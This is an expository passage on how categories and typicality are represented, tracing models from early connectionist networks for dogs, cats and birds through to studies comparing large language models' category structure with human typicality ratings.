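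Lupyan concludes that people only approximate rules, because their mental representations are distributed and graded and never completely leave out the details of the particular case. This seems right for everyday sorting, but if it were true of all human reasoning, it would be hard to explain how anyone proves that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Each odd number is one more than a multiple of two, so the sum is two more than a multiple of two and therefore even, whether or not the numbers are typical.

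### One scale or two

In reply to Osherson and Smith, as described earlier, Hampton argued that typicality and membership depend on a single scale of similarity. As similarity increases, membership levels off while typicality keeps rising. Hampton compares this to notes on a piano. Everyone agrees that the top two notes are high and that one is higher than the other, and both judgments are based on pitch.

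If membership came close to 0 without ever reaching it, a mountain would be furniture to some tiny degree, because it is at least a physical object. Hampton avoids this with a curve that reaches both ends. Let *S* be an item's similarity to the category, *L* the level below which nothing belongs, and *H* the level above which everything does. Membership *M* is 0 below *L* and 1 above *H*. In between, it is

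- 2((*S* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*))² up to the halfway point
- 1 − 2((*H* − *S*)/(*H* − *L*))² after it

If *L* is 4 and *H* is 8, bookends with a similarity of 6 have a membership of 0.5. A stool at 9 and a chair at 12 both have a membership of 1, but the chair is more typical.

Typicality predicts membership well for furniture, but less well for categories that have a scientific definition. Whales, mentioned earlier, are one exception. Seahorses are another, because people count them as fish more readily than their typicality predicts. Hampton thinks people defer to biologists about what counts as a fish, but rely on similarity when they rate typicality. This is close to a dual theory, except that biologists supply the core definition.

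Typicality may also involve more than one scale. Walkington, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Middle School Students' and Mathematicians' Judgments of Mathematical Typicality*, asked both groups how common various numbers and shapes are in everyday life, and how likely a fact about one is to hold for others. Equilateral triangles, for example, are familiar, but they have special properties, so a fact about them may not hold for other triangles. Mathematicians distinguished the two kinds of typicality, while middle school students largely didn't.

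Ordinary similarity can't determine which numbers are even, since 7 is more like 8 in most ways than 798 is. But scoring numbers on a single scale can come close if one feature has enough weight. For example, the last digit could add 3 points if it is even and subtract 3 if it is odd, every other digit could add or subtract 1 in the same way, and a number would be called even if its total was above 0.

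| Number | Last digit | Other digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +3 | +2 | 5 |
| 8 | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| 34 | +3 | −1 | 2 |
| 798 | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| 801 | −3 | +2 | −1 |

This puts every number of up to three digits in the right category. It also makes 8 a better even number than 34, and 400 a better one than 798. If people's totals are sometimes off by 2 in either direction, they will occasionally call 798 odd, but never 400. The same scale then accounts for both the ratings and the mistakes, without a separate core.

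However well the scale does on short numbers, it differs from the definition. The total for 7,999,998 is −3, so someone who relied on the scale would always call this even number odd. Even if the last digit had more weight, the scale would still fail on some longer numbers. The definition gives the other digits no weight, and a person who knows this can look at the 8 again and correct the answer.

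## Dogs, birds and fish: how small neural networks learn categories from examples

A person chose the weights for the scale that rated 8 as a better even number than 34, already knowing that the last digit mattered. A neural network has to learn its weights from examples. By the 1980s psychologists were building small networks that did this for categories such as dog and bird, partly to see whether a learner needs to store a prototype. These networks are tiny by current standards, so researchers can work out exactly how they sort things.

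### Fifty dogs

In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (1985), McClelland and Rumelhart imagine a little boy who sees many different dogs, each only once and each with a different name. Their network has 24 units, 16 for a dog's appearance and 8 for its name. Each dog is a pattern of +1s and −1s across these units. No unit stands for "dog", and none has to stand for anything we have a word for, such as a tail. Only the whole pattern represents the dog, which is why this is called a distributed representation.

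Every unit connects to every other unit. When a pattern arrives, each unit gets an external input from the pattern and an internal input, which is the weighted sum of the other units' activations. The units affect each other for 50 cycles, and by then their activations have stopped changing. Then the weights change so that next time each unit's internal input will be closer to its external one. If the two matched exactly, the other units could supply any missing part of the pattern.

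The rule for changing the weights is the delta rule:

change in weight = *S* × (external input − internal input) × activation of the sending unit

Here *S* is a small number that controls how fast the network learns. Suppose a unit has an external input of 1 and an internal input of 0.4, so the error is 0.6. If *S* is 0.1, the weight from a unit with an activation of 0.5 goes up by 0.03, and the weight from a unit with an activation of −0.5 goes down by 0.03. When the same pattern comes back, the two changes together raise the internal input from 0.40 to 0.43. The five-letter network described at the start learned in much the same way, except that somebody had to label its examples, which isn't necessary here because the pattern itself is the correct answer.

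McClelland and Rumelhart made the dogs from a prototype, a random pattern of 16 elements. For each dog they flipped each element with probability 0.2, so a typical dog differed from the prototype in about three places. They gave the dogs random names. After seeing 50 dogs, the network responded more strongly to the prototype than to any distorted version of it, and it could complete the prototype when given only part of it.

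The network didn't have to be trained on the prototype to do this. At these odds, one or two of the 50 dogs would probably match it by chance, but the result doesn't depend on them. Two elements with the same sign in the prototype also have the same sign in a given dog if neither or both have flipped, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. So in about 34 of the 50 dogs, the delta rule makes each of the two units a better predictor of the other. The smaller number of remaining dogs push the weights the other way. The same thing happens for every pair of elements, so the weights come to reflect which elements go together in the prototype.

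The network also retains some effects of the last few dogs, because no later dogs have corrected them yet. It retains almost nothing of the names, since each one occurred only once. If people had called every dog "dog", the network would have linked that name to the prototype.

### Dogs, cats and bagels in one set of weights

McClelland and Rumelhart next tested whether one network could learn three categories: dogs, cats and bagels. The dog and cat prototypes agree on 12 of their 16 visual elements. The bagel prototype agrees with each of them on 8, no more than expected by chance. The network received 50 distorted examples of each category, this time with the right name attached to every example.

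When the researchers then gave the network the name of any of the three categories, it produced the right sign on all 16 visual units. When they gave it a prototype's appearance, it produced the right name. The dog pattern did not noticeably interfere with the cat pattern. The network stores everything it has learned in the same 552 weights (24 units with 23 incoming connections each), so no part of it holds only what it has learned about dogs.

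The delta rule keeps similar patterns apart. Early in training, the network does worse on dogs and cats than on bagels. But the remaining errors are then mainly on the elements that distinguish the two animals, so the weights keep changing there. In another simulation, the network learned the dog prototype along with two particular dogs, Rover and Fido, which it received repeatedly. Rover differed from the prototype in a single element, and the network still gave the right name for each by putting strong weights on that element.

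The network didn't need the names to learn the three appearances. When trained without them, it could still complete a dog, a cat or a bagel from any part that belonged to only one of them. If the part fitted both a dog and a cat, it produced a blend. So a network can form something like categories before anyone tells it which categories there are, though it can't learn what people call them.

### Adding up examples

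The experiments on prototypes and exemplars assumed that people use one or the other, or perhaps both. In a distributed network, the same weights can produce either kind of behavior. McClelland and Rumelhart trained a network on five patterns based on strings of five letters. When each pattern differed from the prototype in two letters, training strengthened the response to the trained patterns more than the response to the prototype (0.29 versus 0.24 on their measure). When each differed in only one letter, training strengthened the response to the prototype more (0.28 versus 0.24).

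Knapp and Anderson (1983), in *A Theory of Categorization Based on Distributed Memory Storage*, explain this with some short algebra. Their network is simpler still. It links each example to a response, such as the category's name, and just adds the resulting weights together. Write each example as *p* + *d*ᵢ, where *p* is the prototype and *d*ᵢ is the way that example deviates from it. After *n* examples, the strength of the response to an item *x* is

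*n*(*p* · *x*) + (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) · *x*

The dot means multiplying two patterns element by element and adding up the results. If there are many examples, their deviations mostly cancel, and the response depends mainly on how similar *x* is to the prototype. If there are few, they don't cancel, and *x* gets a stronger response if it resembles a particular example. Knapp and Anderson found the same shift in people who learned to classify random patterns of dots. After a few examples, people classified new patterns by their similarity to those examples, and after many, by their similarity to the prototype.

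Just by adding up its experiences, this network calculates the same family resemblance scores as the method Rosch and Mervis used on the attribute lists for furniture and fruit. Suppose it receives AB, BC, CD and DE once each, all with the same response. Each letter's weight is then the number of members that contain it, which is 1 for A and E and 2 for B, C and D. Adding these weights gives responses of 3, 4, 4 and 3 to the four members. Rosch and Mervis's method gives the same scores by counting attributes.

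### Keeping every example

Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, shows that a learner can also produce a prototype without storing any summary. In this model, called MINERVA 2, every experience leaves its own record, even if it repeats an earlier one. The model summarises them only when it needs to recall something:

1. It compares the cue, such as a category's name, with every record at once. The similarity is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated record.
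2. It cubes each similarity, which makes close matches count for much more. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.512 and 0.008, a ratio of 64 to 1.
3. It multiplies each record by its cubed similarity and adds up the results. Hintzman calls this sum the echo.

In one test, the model stored nine examples of a category, each differing from the prototype in 4 of 13 features. Given the category's name, it returned an echo that differed from the prototype in the sign of only one feature, so the echo was closer to the prototype than any stored example. The match was worse with fewer examples to add up. Across 20 runs, the average correlation with the prototype was 0.79 for nine examples and 0.62 for three.

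Like Medin and Schaffer's model, this one predicts that people forget studied examples faster than the prototype. After Hintzman erased three quarters of the stored features at random, the model's accuracy fell further for old examples than for prototypes. Classifying an old example depends heavily on its own record, while a prototype moderately resembles many records, and some information survives in each. Hintzman points out that these categories have no defining features, and that the model wouldn't treat such features specially if they existed.

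McClelland and Rumelhart admit that a model storing each example separately would make the same predictions in most of their simulations. They prefer to combine examples as they are stored, because separate records seem to need unlimited space and nobody has shown that people keep them. They also argue that people learn by correcting errors. People remember more when they space out their practice, which makes sense if they learn most from what they have begun to forget. These arguments are reasonable but not decisive, since failing to find separate records doesn't show that there are none.

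Hintzman has a stronger argument for combining examples later. Suppose you have learned the strings ACE, ADF, BDE and BCF, and you have to say what follows AC. ACE matches the cue in two of its three letters, ADF and BCF match in one, and BDE matches in none. If you add up the similarities, E gets 2/3 and F gets 1/3 + 1/3, which is a tie. If you cube each similarity before adding, E gets 8/27 and F gets 2/27, so the answer is E.

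A network with one unit per letter can't learn these strings using the delta rule. According to McClelland and Rumelhart, the network can learn a set of patterns perfectly only if each unit's external input is a weighted sum of the other units' activations, a condition they call linear predictability. In the four strings, neither A nor C alone helps predict the last letter; only the combination does. The same problem arises with fish and chips, and with gin and tonic. People cope well with such categories. In one experiment that both papers discuss, people had less trouble learning a category that no weighted sum could capture than one that a weighted sum could.

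McClelland and Rumelhart reply that the network can succeed if it has units that respond to combinations of features, such as A and C together. They concede that their choice of these units is "rather ad hoc". Hintzman adds that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so you can't include them all. The network needs a way to learn which ones are useful.

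### Plants, animals, birds and fish

Hidden units can learn to do this if there is a way to work out how their weights should change. The usual method is backpropagation, which works backwards from the output errors to find how much each weight contributed to them. In 1990 David Rumelhart described a network that learned about living things through backpropagation. In *Semantics Without Categorization*, Rogers and McClelland describe a larger version with 21 items: four trees, four flowers, four birds, four fish and five mammals.

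The network receives an item and a type of question, such as "canary" and "can", and has to turn on the right answers, here "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The item first produces a pattern on one layer of hidden units. A second hidden layer combines this pattern with the question, because what a canary can do is different from what it looks like. Nobody specifies the patterns on the hidden layers in advance.

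Training starts with small random weights, so all 21 items produce nearly the same pattern. The patterns for plants and animals separate first, while those for different animals remain very similar. Later, the birds separate from the fish and the trees from the flowers. Individual items, such as the canary and the robin, separate last. Rogers and McClelland cite studies in which infants also make broad distinctions before fine ones.

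The order comes from small weight changes that either accumulate or cancel. Because all thirteen animals can move, a change that improves the network's answers about one often improves its answers about the other twelve, and these changes add up. A change that helps only with the canary tends to make the answers about the robin worse, and the next question about a robin partly undoes it. The network can learn what is special about canaries only once it gives canaries and robins different patterns.

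Children learn names in a different order. They usually learn "bird" before both "animal" and "canary", which is surprising if they distinguish animals from plants first. Rogers and McClelland explain that by the time naming starts, the network already represents birds as similar to each other and fairly different from fish. When it learns to call a canary a "bird", it correctly extends the name to the robin. It also extends "animal" to the robin, but less well to the salmon, and it wrongly extends "canary" to the robin.

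Rogers and McClelland also use this network to suggest an answer to Murphy and Medin's question of why some sets of things, such as dogs, form coherent categories while others, such as things that are either blue or orange, don't. According to them, a set forms a coherent category when the properties its members share go along with many other properties, which is called coherent covariation. Something with feathers probably also has wings and a beak, but something yellow might be a canary, a daisy or a school bus. The network therefore learns similar patterns for feathered things but not for yellow things.

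I think this answers about half of the question. It explains why a learner with no prior theory of birds would give some features more weight than others, and why it would ignore features such as being made on a Thursday, which don't covary with any others. But the ugly duckling problem remains, because the researchers choose the properties. If they gave the network twenty properties that all depended on colour, colour would covary with many properties, and yellow things would become a good category.

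In Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson's experiments, people sorted cartoon animals by one feature even when several features went together. This doesn't directly conflict with the account, because those people sorted ten unfamiliar animals in one sitting, while the network is a model of slow learning over years.

### Typicality as a position on an axis

Rogers and McClelland's explanations rely on simulations. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, prove some of the same results for a simpler network. It has one hidden layer, and each unit's activation is just the weighted sum of its inputs. The hidden layer doesn't let the network compute anything it couldn't compute without one, but it greatly changes how the network learns.

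Their main tool is the singular value decomposition. It takes a table showing which items in the training data have which properties and splits it into simpler tables that add up to the original. Each simpler table is built from three things: a position *v*ᵢ for every item *i* along an axis, a weight *u*ₘ for every property *m*, and a number *s*, the singular value, which measures how much of the data the axis accounts for. The entry for item *i* and property *m* in the simpler table is *s* × *u*ₘ × *v*ᵢ.

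An axis often corresponds to a distinction between categories. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one axis separates the animals from the plants, and two weaker axes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its position on an axis. On an axis that separates birds from fish, the most typical birds are at one end and the most typical fish at the other, and a rose is near the middle because it is neither.

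They also define the prototype as the list of property weights. If *o*ᵢₘ is 1 when item *i* has property *m* and 0 when it doesn't, then

- *v*ᵢ = (1/*s*) Σₘ *u*ₘ *o*ᵢₘ
- *u*ₘ = (1/*s*) Σᵢ *v*ᵢ *o*ᵢₘ

(Saxe and colleagues scale *s* by the number of items, which makes no difference here.) An item is typical if it has properties with large weights, and a property has a large weight if typical items have it. The prototype is therefore an average of all the items in which typical ones count for more. Although the typicalities and weights depend on each other, the two equations have definite solutions, one for each axis, and the network reaches them by gradually correcting its errors.

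The singular value also determines when the network learns each axis. If an axis starts with a very small strength *ε*, the time to learn it is about

*t* = (*τ*/*s*) ln(*s*/*ε*)

where *τ* sets the unit of time. The logarithm changes slowly, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. In data with a tree-like structure, such as animals and plants, broad distinctions have larger singular values, and the network learns them first. Without the hidden layer, the time is *τ* ln(*s*/*ε*), and the network learns all the distinctions at about the same time.

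### AB, BC, CD and DE

The four letter items show how these equations produce typicality in a category with no common feature. The largest singular value of their table is 1.90. The axis that goes with it has these typicalities and prototype weights:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Typicality | Attribute-count score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 3 |
| BC | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 4 |
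| CD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 4 |
| DE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 3 |
| Prototype weight | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.20 | | |

For example, the equations give AB a typicality of (0.20 + 0.51)/1.90, or 0.37, and C a weight of (0.60 + 0.60)/1.90, or 0.63. The middle items are more typical than the outer ones, in the same order as the attribute-count scores. However, an attribute count treats B, C and D alike because each appears in two items, while this method gives C a larger weight because both of its items are typical.

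The next axis has a singular value of 1.62 and separates AB and BC from CD and DE. Ignoring the logarithm, it takes nearly a fifth longer to learn than the first. Until the network learns it, the network relies on the first axis, which predicts A with a strength of 0.14, B with 0.36 and C with 0.45 when given AB. AB doesn't contain C, but the network predicts C most strongly because it is so typical of the category. The second axis doesn't correct this mistake, because it gives C a weight of 0. The third does, and it takes about 60% longer to learn than the first.

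Saxe and colleagues found the same effect in their own example, where the network at first increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly, then stops predicting it. They compare this to young children saying that worms have bones. No child has seen a worm's bones, so the belief is hard to explain if children only record what they observe. It makes sense if they learn what animals are generally like before they learn about worms.

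A category can have far less in common than these four items do and still be learnable. Saxe and colleagues consider *K*ₒ items that tend to share *K*f features, hidden among *N*ₒ items and *N*f features in all. A member has each of the category's features with probability *p*, and features otherwise turn up with a lower probability *q*. They define the category's coherence as

*C* = [(*p* − *q*)² / (*q*(1 − *q*))] × *K*ₒ*K*f / √(*N*ₒ*N*f)

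The network learns the category only if *C* is greater than 1, and learns it better as *C* grows. For a category with 40 items and 40 features among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, the fraction in square brackets is 1 and *C* is 1,600/1,265, or about 1.26. With 35 items and 35 features, *C* would be about 0.97, too low for the network to learn the category.

Each feature has only a 0.6⁴⁰ chance, or about one in a billion, of belonging to all 40 members, and it also appears in a fifth of the items outside the category. Someone looking for a defining feature would find none, but the network would still learn the category. This is a very clear case of learning by family resemblance, though Saxe and colleagues built the category into the data.

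### What the linear model leaves out

You can't tell from typicality on an axis whether a pair belongs to the category. The same formula gives BD, a non-member, a score of 0.54, which is higher than AB's. A cut-off low enough to include AB and DE also includes AC, AD, BD, BE and CE, and excludes only AE. This is partly because the network received only members, so it had no examples of pairs to exclude. Adding non-members to the training examples wouldn't fix this, because no weighted sum can separate the four members from the other six pairs.

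The same limitation affects more ordinary categories. Rogers and McClelland mention that when children decide what a new fact applies to, they rely more on shape than colour for toys, but more on colour for food. In a purely linear model, colour has the same effect whether the thing is a toy or a food. Rumelhart's network can handle this difference because its hidden units aren't linear. Saxe and colleagues say that the phenomena their model captures "barely scratch the surface" of how people understand things. Among much else, the model leaves out how meaning depends on context, how people work out what causes what, and how they keep track of who did what to whom.

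### A definition written in weights?

Once training stops, a network's weights are fixed, and so is its answer to every possible input. In Rumelhart's network, the unit for the name "bird" turns on strongly when the pattern on the last hidden layer falls within a certain region. Someone could pick a cut-off for the unit, say 0.5, and write down the region exactly. Everything the network labels a bird would meet this condition, and nothing else would. The network therefore seems to have a definition of "bird", though a very long one.

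The network follows the definition, since it multiplies all those numbers and adds them up. The objection that nobody follows the definition was a good one for art, but it therefore fails here. In this respect the network fits the classical view better than people do.

Rogers and McClelland would probably resist this conclusion. They say that categories have "no real existence" in the model's internal representations, where there are only crowded regions of a space. The weights to the name unit, not the internal representations, set the boundary between birds and other things, and these weights depend on what people call things. The network could equally well learn "pet", which applies to the canary, the dog and the cat, even though its internal representations don't group them together. Their view seems right about the internal representations, but it doesn't show that the network as a whole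 lacks a definition, because the weights to the name unit are part of the network too.

Networks that give the same answers can also have different weights. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data from different random starting weights. When the starting weights were small, the hidden units of the two networks behaved very differently, but the networks represented nearly identical similarities between items. When the starting weights were large, even these similarities differed, although both networks learned to give the same outputs. The weights could still be a definition, since a concept can have more than one equivalent definition, as a square does.

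You can't tell from the weights alone when the network is wrong. If it calls a bat a bird, then the bat meets the condition written in its weights, because that condition only describes what the network does. We call this a mistake because we use another standard for "bird", such as what biologists say. A definition of "bird" has to supply that standard, or at least agree with it. The weights give a necessary and sufficient condition for the network to *call* something a bird, but any machine that always gives the same answer to the same input has such a condition, whether it sorts birds well, badly or at random.

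So it seems more accurate to say that these networks have a concept of the category without a definition of it, even though you can state exactly how they apply the word. You could print out all 552 weights of the network that learned dogs, cats and bagels, but showing someone a few dogs would be a better way to explain what a dog is.

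## Robins and penguins in large language models

The network that learned dogs, cats and bagels had 552 weights, and researchers designed every pattern it received. A large language model has billions of weights and learns from ordinary text, mostly by predicting the next word or word fragment. Psychologists have spent fifty years collecting people's ratings of how typical different members of a category are. Researchers can use these ratings to check whether "bird" has the same structure in a model as it does for people, with robins as typical members and penguins as atypical ones.

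### Matching categories, weak typicality

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from two studies by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They compared the ratings with the embeddings in more than 40 models, most of which had between 300 million and 72 billion weights. They couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the method requires access to a model's internal numbers.

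Shani and colleagues first checked whether the embeddings of items from the same human category are close together. They used k-means, a procedure that places centres among the embeddings, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. They set the number of groups to the number of human categories.

The researchers compared the groups with the categories using adjusted mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about an item's category from its group, beyond what you would expect by chance. For example, there are three ways to split robin, sparrow, chair and sofa into two pairs. Pairing the two birds gives you one bit of information about the category (the answer to one yes-or-no question). The other two splits give you none, so a random split gives a third of a bit on average. The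 adjusted score sets this average to 0 and a perfect match to 1, so the splits that give no information score −0.5.

The models averaged about 0.45 with their input-layer embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60. This is a moderate match, though choosing the best layer for each model inflates the result a little. The input-layer average is also hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed figures, which range from 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT and are below 0.1 for most other models.

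The typicality results were much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding is to the embedding of its category's name, for example "robin" to "bird". They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They then ranked the items by closeness and by people's ratings. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. These are some of the results for input-layer embeddings:

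| Model | Rosch, 48 items | Rosch, 552 items | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 449 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (text part) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion weights) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion weights) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Most of the models had correlations below 0.2. The correlations were usually even lower at the layers where the groups best matched human categories, and BERT's fell to −0.12 on the smallest set.

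It is odd that Word2Vec does better than Llama 3 in this table. Word2Vec is a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed list of numbers and can't write a sentence, while Llama 3 can write a competent essay about penguins. The test probably isn't measuring how much a model has learned about birds.

### Do models compress too much?

Shani and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that models compress their categories more aggressively than people do. They score any way of grouping the items by

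*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + *β* × *D*

where a lower score is better. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the complexity, the number of bits that an item's group tells you about which item it is. Eight items have a complexity of 0 if they are all in one group, 1 if they are in two groups of four, and 3 if each has its own group. *D* is the distortion, the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The weight *β* was 1. Using fewer groups reduces complexity but usually increases distortion, so a good score requires a compromise.

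Shani and colleagues found that the k-means groups scored better than the human categories at every number of groups they tried. They conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these are more useful for flexible reasoning.

This doesn't follow, because k-means works by reducing distortion, which is one of the two terms in the score. In a space with one dimension that mostly records whether an animal flies or swims, robin, swallow and flying fish might be at 0, 1 and 2, and penguin, salmon and trout at 8, 9 and 10. K-means would group the first three together and the last three together, for a distortion of 0.67. The correct categories, birds and fish, have a distortion of 12.67. Complexity is 1 either way, so *L* is 1.67 for the k-means groups and 13.67 for the correct ones.

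The human categories were therefore compared with groups chosen by nearly the same standard used to score them. There is also no evidence that the models use the k-means groups. A fairer test would also run k-means on people's own judgments of similarity, in which whales are presumably close to sharks. If k-means beat the human categories there too, as it probably would, the original result would not show that models compress more aggressively than people.

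Shani and colleagues also found that *L* didn't predict how well 13 of the models did on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. They take this to mean that efficient compression isn't the same as ability. The result could equally mean that *L* doesn't measure anything the models rely on.

The weak typicality correlations still need an explanation, and part of it may be that closeness to a category's name is a poor measure of typicality. Rosch and Mervis measured typicality by the features that an item shares with other members, and Saxe and colleagues by its position on an axis. Neither of these involves the word "bird". The embedding of "bird" reflects everything people write about birds in general, including birdwatching and bird flu, and a robin needn't be closer to all that than a penguin is. An input-layer embedding also can't separate the two meanings of "orange". Many models split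 words into fragments as well, and the average of a few fragments may be a bad stand-in for the whole word. (Shani and colleagues found that the number of fragments didn't explain their results, so this can't be the main problem.)

### Asking for ratings

Rosch asked students to rate how typical items were of a category, and researchers can ask a language model to do the same. In *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, Heyman and Heyman (2023) gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, lists of items and asked how typical each one was of its category. Averaged across categories, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.58 in a set of Dutch norms and at 0.60 to 0.64 in a set of English norms. The best measure based on word embeddings in their earlier work had averaged 0.37 on the same Dutch norms.

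ChatGPT's ratings agreed with the average rating slightly less well than a typical participant's did, but they were about as consistent over time as people's are. When Heyman and Heyman repeated the questions a few days later, ChatGPT's two sets of ratings had an average correlation of about 0.85, compared with 0.87 for people tested a day apart.

ChatGPT did worst on birds, the standard example in this field. Its correlation with the human average was 0.19 for the Dutch norms, lower than that of all 28 human participants. For musical instruments its correlation was 0.92, higher than that of all 28. These norms were public, so the model may have seen them during training, but if it had simply memorised them it should have done better on birds.

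The contrast with Shani and colleagues' results is large, although the studies used different models and norms. GPT-3.5 was also more capable than the models behind the earlier word embeddings, so asking directly may not explain all of the improvement from 0.37. Still, a model's answers can clearly show a gradient that is barely present in the distance between two embeddings. In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 how typical books were of their genres and tweets by members of Congress were of their parties. Its ratings matched people's at least as well as the best earlier measure, which needed training on hundreds of thousands of documents. Several other models of the time did only moderately well.

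Both results come from models that are now far out of date, and newer models may well do better.

### Probabilities and first answers

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so you can also test it for typicality effects without asking for ratings. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) compared the probabilities of sentences about typical and untypical members with Rosch's ratings and found correlations between 0.24 and 0.41. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on 50 variants of each model, made by randomly switching off some of its units. The typicality effect was weaker than in the original models but didn't disappear, and it was strongest for categories that were common in the training text. Typical items weren't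 more frequent than untypical ones in the training text the study checked, so the models weren't just favouring common words.

One problem with using probabilities is that people seldom write "A sparrow is a bird", because everyone knows it. Roberts and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the GPT-2 variants unexpectedly disagreed more about typical items than about atypical ones.

More recent models also show some sensitivity to typicality in narrower categories. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 ordinary things, such as dogs and drinking glasses. They then tested eight models on pairs of sentences, one calling the kind people thought of most readily a type of the thing, and the other calling the kind they thought of least readily a type of it. For glasses, the two kinds were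 a glass tumbler and a shot glass. The best model, a 70-billion-weight version of Llama, gave the first sentence the higher probability in 61% to 73% of pairs (guessing would get 50%), depending on how many kinds people had listed.

These numbers are low, but the task is hard. Kinds of glass share most of their features, so there is less typicality to detect than among birds. The same model also did better when people's preference was stronger, as you would expect if it had learned a gradient of typicality. It was correct 70% of the time for the largest differences and 59% for the smallest.

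When the models produced their own lists, their answers matched people's much less. At most 25% of their top answers were the same. For dogs, people's first five answers included dachshund and chihuahua, while one model's included beagle and husky.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 models, including recent closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model received prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." up to eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers to the tree prompt, while 31% of people name oak first. Across 20 categories that psychologists had tested on people, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. When asked for a fruit, about 14% of people say "orange", but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange".

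The models' less common answers suggest that they have a ranking of category members as well as a prototype. When the answer isn't "carrot", it is "broccoli" 83% of the time, and when it isn't "apple", it is "mango" 77% of the time. A model that repeats its favourite could still have such a ranking, just as a person who always names the best example of a tree will say "oak" every time, however finely they could rank the others. Word frequency again doesn't explain the favourites, since "potato" is more common in text than "carrot" but accounted for only 4 of 828 vegetable answers.

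Much of the uniformity seems to come from the later stages of training. Parikh tested one model, OLMo 3.1, before and after developers trained it on examples of good answers. The share of its answers that matched the most popular one rose from 23% to 54%. But the model already favored the most popular answer before this step. When Parikh compared about six popular answers in each category, the most popular one had the highest probability in 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. The model seems to have learned the order of popularity from ordinary text, and the later training seems to have made it give the most popular answers more often.

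Researchers could easily give a model Armstrong and colleagues' test and ask whether 8 is a better even number than 34, but nobody seems to have published the result. A high correlation with human typicality ratings for birds wouldn't show that a model lacks a definition of "bird", just as the ratings themselves don't show that people lack one.

### Concepts drawn from descriptions

The embedding of the word "bat" is a poor guide to what a model has learned about bats, because it represents both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided this problem by using descriptions. They showed Llama 3 example pairs of descriptions and words, then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", to complete with the right word. With 24 example pairs, it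 gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. They then studied the pattern of activity that each new description produced in the model.

Xu and colleagues averaged these patterns across the members of each category, such as animals or food, to form a prototype, then assigned each object to the category with the nearest prototype. The assignments matched human labels 91% of the time, compared with 78% for a standard set of word embeddings. Comparing each object with individual members, or exemplars, worked about as well, so the success of the prototype method doesn't show that the model stores prototypes. For the same reason, typicality ratings couldn't be used to tell whether people store prototypes or exemplars.

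The patterns also contained information about differences within a category. Xu and colleagues used them to predict people's ratings of features such as size and speed for animals and age for clothes. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation was 0.82. Typicality presumably depends on features like these, although the ratings didn't measure it. This result is hard to reconcile with Shani and colleagues' claim that models don't capture the internal structure of categories. More likely, the structure is there, but the distance from "robin" to "bird" is a bad way to find it.

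The match with people was only partial. When people chose the odd one out of three objects, the model's patterns predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. People disagree enough that no method could do much better than 68%. The errors were worst where people had relied on colour or texture, since the model was trained only on text.

### A direction, a region or many features

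If a model's categories are graded, it could represent them in several ways. The simplest is as a direction in embedding space, with embeddings farther along it representing more birdlike things, for example. Researchers look for such a direction by training a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. They first wrote a definition of each concept. Another language model then generated thousands of pairs of similarly structured sentences, with the concept present in only one sentence of each pair. In a pair for ambition, one person aims to reach a million followers this year, while another just needs the followers to see something. The probes detected all four concepts well above chance at every layer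 after the input. In a story scored word by word, the ambition score rose above 0.5 when a character showed ambition and fell again afterwards.

A probe is a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of individual features can accept both fish with chips and gin with tonic but reject both fish with gin and chips with tonic. But the probe takes as input an embedding from many earlier layers, which may already have computed which combinations are present. So a category can depend on combinations of features in the text and still be a single direction inside the model.

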